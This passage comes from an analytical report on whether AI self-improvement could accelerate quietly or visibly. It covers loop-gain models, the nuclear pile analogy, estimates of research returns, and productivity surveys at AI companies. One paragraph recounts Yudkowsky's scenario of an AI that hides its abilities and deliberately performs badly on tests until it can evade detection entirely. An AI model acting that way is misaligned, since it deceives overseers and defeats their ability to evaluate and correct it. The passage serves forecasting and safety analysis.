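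Christiano, by contrast, described improving AI as one job among many in 2022, and guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year outside AI research.

So far, coding has moved much faster than the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The gap between coding and the rest of the economy is consistent with narrow abilities coming first, but slow adoption of equally good broad abilities would also produce it. Either way, normal GDP growth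 is weak evidence that the loop gain is low.

### Christiano's case without the threshold

Christiano's 2022 remarks were part of a reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the reply, Christiano defends the argument for visible acceleration and also denies that k = 1 is the threshold that matters.

Christiano first described the view he took Soares and Yudkowsky to hold, in which early AI can improve some parts of its own design, but the gains run out because people built the rest. Then an innovation, perhaps a single one, pushes k above one for the improvements that AI can make by itself. After that, progress needs no human effort and is much faster than human research. Until then, people do most of the research, and the world looks much as it did before.

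In the picture he prefers, which he called the boring one, AI automates parts of research while people still add value in others. The improvements it makes resemble those from ordinary research and spread between companies. Progress accelerates over years, and returns are above one well before takeoff, but this has no dramatic effect because progress is still slow relative to human abilities. One can forecast the takeoff by measuring how fast AI improves while people do the research.

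He did not say exactly what this k includes, but presumably it covers the whole research effort, including the people and chips funded by growing AI revenue and investment, which the multiplier argument treats as outside inputs. The company with loop gains of 0.5 through software and 0.3 through each of two revenue channels is below the threshold, with a multiplier of 2, if only software is counted, but above it if all three loops are counted, because their gains add up to 1.1.

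A gain above one can also look undramatic for a long time. Suppose the total gain is 1.2, β is 1, no inputs grow for outside reasons, and software efficiency initially triples every year. In the research equation, the rate of progress then doubles in 2.3 years, again in a little over a year, and again in about seven months. Outsiders could follow this acceleration, and nothing special would happen when the gain from the software loop alone later passes one.

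The two arguments can therefore both describe the same growth, but the warning depends on different conditions. The multiplier argument requires k to rise slowly enough for feedback to build up, while Christiano's requires AI-driven research to run at about the pace of human research when it takes over. A company whose AI researchers worked alone, with a much shorter generation time than the humans they replaced, would not meet Christiano's condition. Ord identifies generation time as the quantity that forecasts of this kind neglect.

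Soares answered that he expected a sudden change mainly because of a threshold like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, rather than because of self-improvement. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the two. If one new design made AI far more capable all at once, no strong feedback loop, rising multiplier or years of steady acceleration would have to come first.

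## The argument that the approach to the threshold can be quiet

The opposing view is that the years before the threshold could look ordinary, because a feedback loop has little effect until its gain exceeds one, and soon after that has a large effect. Defenders of this view have long explained it by comparison with nuclear reactors. The comparison predates the debate and offers support to both sides.

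### Minds as piles

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) used a comparison with a nuclear pile to answer Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to. On her view, an idea put into a machine causes a response that soon dies away. Turing compared this to the disturbance caused by a neutron entering a pile below critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that a few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

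Turing described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not offer it as evidence. His multiplication also differs from the loop gain, because a mind that has more ideas does not necessarily get better at having them.

### The Chicago pile

The feedback multiplier also applies to uranium piles. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and a pile with k below one multiplies them by 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the neutron count is 10, 20 and 100 times what the uranium would give off by itself. The reciprocals, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, lie on a straight line when plotted against k, and the line reaches zero at k = 1. Anyone who can count the neutrons can therefore extend the line to predict when a growing pile will go critical.

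Fermi's team built its pile in layers and measured it as it grew. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes these measurements and compares the expected critical size with the observed one. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57. The team added layer 57 with neutron-absorbing cadmium in place. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* notes that any one of the cadmium strips could hold the pile below the threshold. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Fermi was so sure of the result on the day of the experiment that he stopped for lunch before withdrawing the rod any further.

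Nobody outside the room could have noticed the crossing. The pile stood in an abandoned rackets court in the middle of the University of Chicago, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). It ran at only about half a watt, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Pile-1*, so it had no shielding or cooling. After the crossing, the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, and the pile still produced less power than a torch bulb.

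So the few people with instruments could predict the threshold to within one layer, while nobody else could see it approaching. The slow view depends on AI companies, or people they report to, having something like Fermi's counter.

Even then, Fermi's method would mislead them. A pile settles at its new level within seconds or minutes of each change, but an AI company's rate of progress takes years to settle. In the earlier example of a three-year climb to the threshold, with λ at 0.5 and outside inputs tripling every year, feedback makes progress 1.08 times as fast after one year and 1.36 times as fast after two. The reciprocals are 0.92 and 0.74, and a straight line through them reaches zero about four years later, but the company crosses the threshold after one more year.

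### Fast loops and slow loops

Yudkowsky sorts the possible outcomes by k. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work. In an "intelligence combustion", k is barely above one and AI gradually speeds up the world economy. An "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above one for improvements that take very little time.

The emphasis on time comes from the pile's delayed neutrons. About 0.6% of its neutrons emerged when fission products broke down, and the rest, called prompt neutrons, emerged during fission itself. With prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the pile needed the delayed ones to keep going and could grow only as fast as they arrived. A rise in k of about 0.6% would have brought the value for prompt neutrons alone to 1.0006, and the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every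 two minutes.

In AI, building chip factories is a slow loop, while rewriting software or renting more computers is a fast one. Yudkowsky's explosion begins when the fast loops can sustain growth by themselves. He points out that an investment returning 0.1% an hour is far better than one returning 100-fold a year, if the gains can be reinvested. The hourly investment grows about 6,300-fold in a year. If k is 1.1, a small gain doubles in about a week when each pass round the loop takes a day, and in 3.6 years when each pass takes six months.

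But the two thresholds were close together in the pile only because almost all of its neutrons were prompt. The slow loops in AI probably account for much more than 0.6% of the total gain. In the earlier example with three loops, the total gain was already above one, yet the software loop would have to double in strength before it could run away alone. If AI resembles that example, visible growth could continue for years after the first threshold is crossed and before the second is.

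### The argument without the reactor

The case for a quiet approach does not depend on uranium. It rests on four claims:

- Early AI can improve only some parts of its own design, and those gains soon run out.
- Until AI can do better than that, people do most of the research, so progress stays at a human pace.
- A single innovation can carry the loop gain past one.
- AI spends little time near the threshold.

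Together they imply what Yudkowsky calls "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a self-improving AI either gets stuck without outside help or improves very quickly. He accepts that some AI systems could make slow, steady progress between these extremes, but thinks the range need not be wide and that any system inside it would be moving towards the fast end.

### Gains that run out

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself up once, but running the faster version on itself does not lead to runaway improvement.

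A larger example comes from *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008. The economist Robin Hanson describes how Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson says such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and only three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

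These examples support the claim about a system or a small team working alone. But in AI companies, when a model has exhausted the improvements it can find, people supply new ones, and the next model starts from there. The whole process can therefore keep producing gains after each model's own gains run out.

Gains can also diminish without stopping. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth described a simple model of an AI that does all its own research. Its research accumulates at a rate equal to its intelligence, and its intelligence equals the total research so far raised to a power c. If c is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If c is less than 1, it grows as time raised to the power c/(1 − c). Roth concluded that exponential growth requires research with no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

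His model is a special case of the research equation with full automation and a fixed stock of chips. If λ is 1, c is the loop gain, so the model gives the same threshold. But it also casts doubt on a sharp divide between bottleneck and breakthrough, because an AI can improve a great deal without running away over a wide range of values of c. Each doubling of the elapsed time doubles intelligence if c is 0.5, quadruples it if c is two-thirds and multiplies it by 512 if c is 0.9.

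Commenters disputed Roth's conclusion more than his mathematics. One argued that returns above his threshold are common, because a clever trick is more likely to improve a technology by 10% than by a fixed amount. In semiconductors, for example, performance has grown much faster than research spending. The same commenter noted that Roth had held the number of machines fixed. If AI can also build more machines, growth can run away even with much weaker returns to research, though probably over years rather than weeks.

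Another commenter objected that Roth had not defined a scale for intelligence. If one measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the shape of the curve depends on the choice of measure. The software level, A, avoids this problem because it measures how much computing power better software saves.

### Who does the work before the threshold

Yudkowsky considers a case in which mice try to improve the brains of mice and do no better than chance. He raises the possibility that AI will likewise be unable to contribute much until it can do real computer science, which would leave human researchers to make nearly all the improvements up to that point. His median guess in 2013 was that an intelligence explosion would need much more than a better compiler but much less than a fast AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann.

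AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so it is no longer like the mice, which can't contribute to research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already questioned whether AI must be able to do all of the research before it can do much of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems.

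A weaker form of the claim can still hold, because AI can do most of the tasks while the remaining human ones keep the loop gain low. How quiet that period would be depends on how the human share disappears. A comment on Roth's model used Amdahl's law to argue that the change could be abrupt whatever the returns to research. Suppose AI does its part 1,000 times as fast as people, and the human share of the work falls steadily from 100% to zero over ten years. Research is then twice as fast after five years, 10 times as fast after nine, and 91 times as fast about five weeks before the end. In those last five weeks it rises to 1,000 times as fast.

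Most of that increase comes at the end, but a doubling five years earlier is hardly quiet. The same commenter gave a reason to expect even more warning. The last 10% of a job often takes 90% of the effort, so the human share would stay low, and research would be many times faster, for years before full automation. The approach is quiet only if the human share stays high until late and then falls quickly.

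### Whether one innovation is enough

In the most local of Yudkowsky's scenarios, one AI project takes k past one by finding a basic improvement to its algorithms that no other project has. Hanson thinks technology rarely works this way. Engelbart already had the main ideas behind modern computer tools, so Hanson doubts that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates.

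AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a rough historical test. It looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers extrapolated each trend from its past and measured how many years early each advance arrived. Ten advances clearly came more than a century early. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, putting explosive power for a given weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

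Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that 32% of the trends studied had at least one clear jump worth a century or more of progress, and that such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average. Since the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. They were rarer in measures of overall performance than in single features of a product, such as a ship's size. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

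In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, as a jump in AI. Christiano replied that few people had been working on Go, so nobody had filled in the intermediate steps. He expects fewer such jumps in a field that attracts enormous investment, as AI research now does.

Even for nuclear weapons, how sudden the progress looks depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that slowly producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the progress, so the physics of the chain reaction does not fully explain the suddenness. Another objects that anyone who can freely choose the measure and period can make a real jump look smooth.

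Some of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology passed a threshold on a different measure. Airplanes got faster year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Grace argues that people watching rockets could have predicted a similar jump in the 1950s, because a rocket with enough range to cross an ocean has to be very fast. AI research could jump in the same way if models get steadily better at research but contribute little until they are reliable enough to work alone. People who tracked only the pace of research would be surprised by a jump they might have predicted by tracking reliability.

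Even if an innovation raises k overnight, research does not speed up immediately. With the same values as before, if k jumps from zero to 1.1, the model's rate of progress takes 4.4 years to become infinite. If k jumps to 2, progress is 6.5 times as fast after one year and becomes infinite after 15 months. One innovation can thus make the approach to the threshold completely quiet, but takeoff is sudden only if the innovation also raises k far above one or brings a large direct uplift.

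### How long AI stays near the threshold

According to the Nuclear Museum, Fermi and his colleagues had been experimenting with piles since 1939, so they had about three years of subcritical piles to learn from. Yudkowsky correctly remarks that an almost critical pile existed only an hour before the first critical one, but that last step was quick because Fermi already knew how far to pull the rod.

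Comparisons with human evolution are equally flexible. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* matches 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years from our common ancestors with chimpanzees to modern humans correspond to about one year of AI research. Yudkowsky preferred to point to the last 10,000 years, in which people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI. Those years correspond to about half a day. The post calls the comparison forced and doesn't suggest which interval corresponds to the approach to k = 1.

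How long AI stays near the threshold depends on how quickly companies can raise k. In Yudkowsky's 2021 sketch of a fast takeoff, a company sees a promising result and suddenly gives the project ten times as much computing power. That was easier to imagine when the most advanced projects used a small part of the computing power their owners could afford. A company whose computing power grows fourfold a year needs about 20 months for a tenfold increase. If half of its chips serve customers, moving those chips to research only doubles the computing power for research.

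Better algorithms could still raise k quickly, but the post argues that a quiet approach needs terrain "full of gaps", where AI first helps a little with research, then improves for a long time without helping more, and then suddenly becomes superintelligent. The post calls this too specific to believe without evidence. There is some reason to expect one such gap, because the last few research tasks can hold back the rest. But that gap would be in the strength of the feedback loop, and people inside a company could still see AI taking over one task after another.

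### Thresholds other than self-improvement

Soares's view in his 2022 discussion with Christiano avoids most of these objections because it does not depend on k rising. He expected the decisive change to come at whichever threshold AI reaches first, whether that is self-improvement, the threshold between chimpanzees and humans, or one that nobody can foresee. He thought self-improvement would be easier for an AI with a clean, understandable design than for a huge opaque model. Since companies are building the latter, self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period. His median guess was still that AI would do some work on its own design.

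Another participant in that discussion gave reasons to expect such thresholds. Humans can do astrophysics, biotechnology and economics without having evolved a separate ability for each, and these fields all appeared within a few centuries. AI that becomes able to do one science might therefore become able to do many at about the same time, including the science of AI.

Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, that evolution was not selecting them for usefulness, applies here too. The post on Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once the company sets one up, sales rise overnight, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Christiano's answer is weaker for an ability that nobody knows how to produce, since an AI company can't select for an ability before some model shows a trace of it.

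Language models provide some evidence for thresholds of this kind. Early GPT models roughly continued an existing trend in how well programs predicted text, but commenters on the post pointed out that nobody had been able to tell from the trend which practical abilities would appear, or when. Yudkowsky argued that a smooth trend is little comfort if nobody knows where on it the dangerous abilities lie. Christiano replied that he was also willing to forecast gradual change in practical measures, such as spending on AI or the jobs it does, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if those were wrong. The post concludes that the two views predict much the same world until shortly before the end.

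Yudkowsky also described a threshold in behavior. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, because people would catch it if it acted sooner. Its makers would see nothing unusual while it waited. An AI could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, even without a feedback loop. A strong loop would be harder to hide, because an AI that held back in AI research would also hold back the improvements that keep the loop going.

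## Estimates of the returns and of the loop's present strength

How much warning is left depends on how close the loop gain, k, is to one today. AI companies publish too little for anyone to measure k directly, so researchers have estimated the returns parameter, r, from past progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined such an estimate with survey answers about AI's usefulness, which allows a rough estimate of k.

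### How to estimate r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the software level by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency triples every year and research effort also triples, r is 1. If effort only doubles, r is about 1.6, because a tripling is about 1.6 doublings.

The method works only when software improves at a steady percentage rate. Growing effort then offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort equals λ/β, or r.

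If software progress is still speeding up, the method underestimates r. Suppose r is 1, λ and β are both 0.5, and effort triples every year. If the pace of software progress is rising by 20% a year, the method gives 0.67, because software has not yet caught up with the extra effort. Recent data may have this problem, since AI companies expanded rapidly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Leaving AI's own work out of research effort makes effort seem to grow more slowly than it does, so the estimate of r is too high.

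Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the "naive" method and compare it with statistical methods that need more data. With any of these methods, researchers must still decide what to count as research effort. For chess programs, it could be the people working on the best few engines or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues also propose a minimum test for a measure of effort. A model that uses the measure should predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. They found that often no available measure passes.

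### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

Chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, test every proposed change and record how much it improves play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those improvements into computing time saved and measures effort by the number of tests. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above one.

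They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four median estimates were above one, but each came from a single average growth rate, and none was significantly different from one. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess result more weight. The same researchers put r at about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, so returns in software seem unusually high even if they are too low to cause a runaway.

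Forethought started from these results, which ranged from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and adjusted them by judgment. Better training algorithms multiply the gains from later fine-tuning and from faster ways of running a model, which might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. For the case where hardware is held constant, Forethought lowered its range to 0.5 to 2, which straddles the threshold.

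Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. One measured effort by the number of published papers and gave a central estimate of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. However, a count of language papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique that came largely from computer vision.

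The other method estimated r from the growth in OpenAI's resources from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing power made up about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is 0.96. This is probably too low if OpenAI also benefited from academic research, because academic resources grew more slowly than OpenAI's.

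The loop gain, k, also depends on the AI share of research effort, so neither figure is a loop gain by itself. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI replaced all the researchers but the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed, only labour's third of research effort would grow with the software. The AI share would then be one-third, and k would be 0.32 with the OpenAI figure or 0.63 with the paper count. Full automation would eventually make progress 1.5 or 2.7 times as fast as without feedback, but progress would not run away.

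The one-third figure assumes that labour and experiments can replace each other to a moderate degree. This assumption is very uncertain because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that degree conflict.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of historical data will settle the matter. The research equation describes economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, but an AI company might multiply its research labour many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover.

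### Tadepalli's two returns

Tadepalli published newer estimates in October 2026. His model uses two returns figures, one for AI's efficiency and one for its capability, meaning the range of research tasks it can do. In the model, a runaway requires both figures to be above 1.

The central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It comes from dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by growth in research labour of about 2.4-fold. The 2.5-fold figure combines four sources that disagree widely. One tracks the cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test and gives 3.2-fold a year, which alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4. Another counts only algorithmic improvements that help small and large models equally and gives about 9% a year, which alone would put returns at about 0.1.

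The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that METR's tests have a similar mix of short and long tasks to real AI research, which nobody has shown.

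Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above one in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of a runaway, because the ranges only reflect how far the published evidence varies. Most of the disagreement comes from efficiency growth. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ran away, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

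The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, so it may overstate how easily a runaway could happen. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will become much better than people at choosing research directions, which could make a runaway more likely.

### From r to today's k

Even if r is close to 1, today's k is lower to the extent that the AI share, a, is below 1. Estimating k requires knowing how much research effort rises when the software improves.

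Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency, staff and chips had all been growing about threefold a year. Across past models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one point corresponds to roughly 15% better software.

If r is 1, the loop reaches its threshold when research effort rises by the same percentage as the software level. A model that scores one point higher would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

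The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, which comes to about 9% per point when spread over 16 points of improvement. Dividing that rate by the threshold value gives a k of 0.56 and a feedback multiplier of 2.3.

Cunningham and colleagues compare only 9% with 15%, and the conversion to k and to a multiplier is this report's arithmetic on their figures. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2. The table repeats the calculation for those values, assuming the same 16-point improvement. Its last column shows what k would be now if it had risen steadily from zero over those 16 points.

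| Reported uplift | Gain per point | Average k | Multiplier at the average k | Latest k, if it rose steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.13 |

The last column is the most serious reason to doubt that the loop is safely below its threshold. An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the effect of each point grew along the way. If it rose steadily from zero, the latest point's effect would be twice the average, and with a fourfold uplift, k would already be above one. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point probably has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

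The surveys, however, covered people's own work, which is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the OpenAI figures, making people four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. The average k then falls from 0.56 to 0.19, and even if k had risen steadily from zero, it would now be only 0.38. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high.

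Some of the uplift may come from running more AI rather than better AI, since the share of research compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding rose 100-fold. To the extent that money for extra chips made such growth possible, the growth should count as an outside input, not part of the software loop. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the improvement up to Opus 4.8. If the correct figure were 12 points instead of 16, k would be 0.75, and if it were 20, k would be 0.45.

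The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1, and a fourfold uplift would put k at 1.2. If we use Tadepalli's range for efficiency returns instead of r, k could range from 0.25 to 1.4.

The assumption that better algorithms work like more compute is also doubtful. Algorithmic improvements that help mainly in larger training runs might raise capability by less than 6.5 points if run size stays fixed, which would lower k.

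### A check that does not need surveys

Cunningham and colleagues outline another way to estimate k, from a company's research budget. If the company spends its money well, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% times the share of the budget spent on running AI. They also cite evidence that a model one point better is worth about 15–30% more AI labour. Dividing the resulting increase in research effort by the 15% threshold gives a k between one and two times AI's share of the budget.

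A company that spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI would have a k of 0.1 to 0.2. If it spent half, k would be 0.5 to 1. No company publishes this share, and the figure of 15–30% relies on a study from 2023, so the method can't yet replace the surveys. But the method suggests that k could rise quickly. OpenAI's 100-fold increase must have started from a share of 1% or less, and by this method k would have grown roughly in proportion to that share.

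### Why a runaway might need little automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculated how much automation would make growth explosive. They found that automating 13% of tasks throughout the economy would be enough, as would automating 17% of tasks in software and chip research. Automating software research alone would bring growth only to the boundary between fading and becoming explosive.

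The combined threshold is so low because chip research has had much higher returns than software research. Davidson estimated that from 2006 to 2022, each doubling of cumulative research spending on AI chips halved the cost of computing power about five times. Forethought cites this estimate but warns that it may be too high.

A simplified calculation with an r of 5 for chips and 1 for software gives nearly the same threshold. Suppose AI does 17% of the research tasks in each field, and its share of research effort is also 17%. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research effort in each field by 0.17 doublings. This eventually leads to 0.17 doublings of software efficiency and 0.85 doublings of the computing power that a given budget can buy. Better software and cheaper chips both let a company run more AI researchers, so the gains add up to 1.02 doublings of the AI workforce, slightly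 more than the initial doubling. With software alone, the gain would be only 0.17 doublings, and AI would have to do all the research to reach the threshold.

These percentages are compatible with the estimate that k is still below one, even though AI writes most of Anthropic's code. The 17% threshold also requires AI to do 17% of chip research, and it assumes that human-only tasks, which can keep the AI share very low, don't become a bottleneck.

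The two results also describe different loops. The k of 0.56 covers only software, and Cunningham and colleagues leave chips and revenue out of their calibration partly because those loops are slower. In the simplified calculation, the total gain passes one while the software loop's gain is 0.17. Both results could therefore be right, with the software loop below its threshold and the wider economy above its own.

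The wider loop would take much longer to have a visible effect. Chip companies have to design better chips, manufacture them in large numbers and sell them to data centers before the chips can run more AI researchers. If one pass took two years and the total gain were 1.1, a small improvement would take about 15 years to double, four times as long as with six-month passes.

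## Whether acceleration can be seen in the data of 2025 and 2026

Estimates of the loop gain rely largely on staff's reports of their own productivity. If the loop is getting stronger, its effects should also appear in how much research people do, then in finished software, and finally in how fast models improve. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson advised AI companies to track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can do hard research tasks alone, and measure productivity with surveys and randomised trials. By December 2026 there was some evidence of each kind.

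### Researcher productivity

METR ran the best-known randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did tasks that METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) recounts that they were 19% slower with AI but thought it had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is now only of historical interest. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because almost all later figures are self-reports.

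METR began another trial to see how the effect was changing, but many developers would no longer work without AI, and METR judged the data too compromised to be reliable. Bowley warns that posts citing an 18% productivity gain from this trial misread it. Developers who gain the most from AI have the most reason to refuse to work without it, so a trial of those who remain would probably understate the benefit.

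Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster they worked because of AI and how much more valuable their work was. These can differ, since a researcher may use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would have taken a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

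These answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In the company's survey about Claude Opus 4.5, which the LessWrong user wunan pointed out, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3, but fewer than 20 people answered. The fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of 130 people. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff voting with emoji reactions said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. The questions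 and samples changed between surveys, so the upward trend is better supported than any of the numbers.

### Research activity and finished software

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, gives figures on activity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

How much extra research this represents depends on how well code can replace the engineers' other work. Kwa considers two cases in an analysis that METR (2026) published, though some of his colleagues disagree with it. If code is of little use without more of the other work, engineers shift their time away from coding. Merging eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding at least 23 times as fast, and the engineers' research output would be about 2.75 times as high. If extra code can replace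 most other work, engineers spend almost twice as much time coding as before, and AI needs to make coding only 4.2 times as fast.

The eightfold rise makes a very strict bottleneck unlikely. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. So either the other work limits them less strictly than this, or much of the new code is worth little.

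AI also seems to be taking on larger pieces of research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Favaro and Clark found that Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

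OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This measures how much compute the company devotes to AI coding, not how much it benefits. OpenAI presumably would not devote so much compute to AI coding unless it found the work useful, but it could be wrong about how useful the work is.

In a study of the wider software industry that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If AI research works similarly, the amount of code written will greatly overstate how much AI has sped up the production of better models.

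### The growth of capabilities

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether models themselves were improving faster. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a particular date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only one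 year of data from before reasoning models.

Several curves with continuing acceleration fitted almost as well as the two lines. The data therefore don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, as it would under a strengthening feedback loop.

The timing suggests that AI's help was not the main cause of this change. Epoch AI found that its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In 2025, METR's trial still found that AI slowed developers down. The most clearly documented acceleration therefore came before AI could have contributed much to research, and it coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

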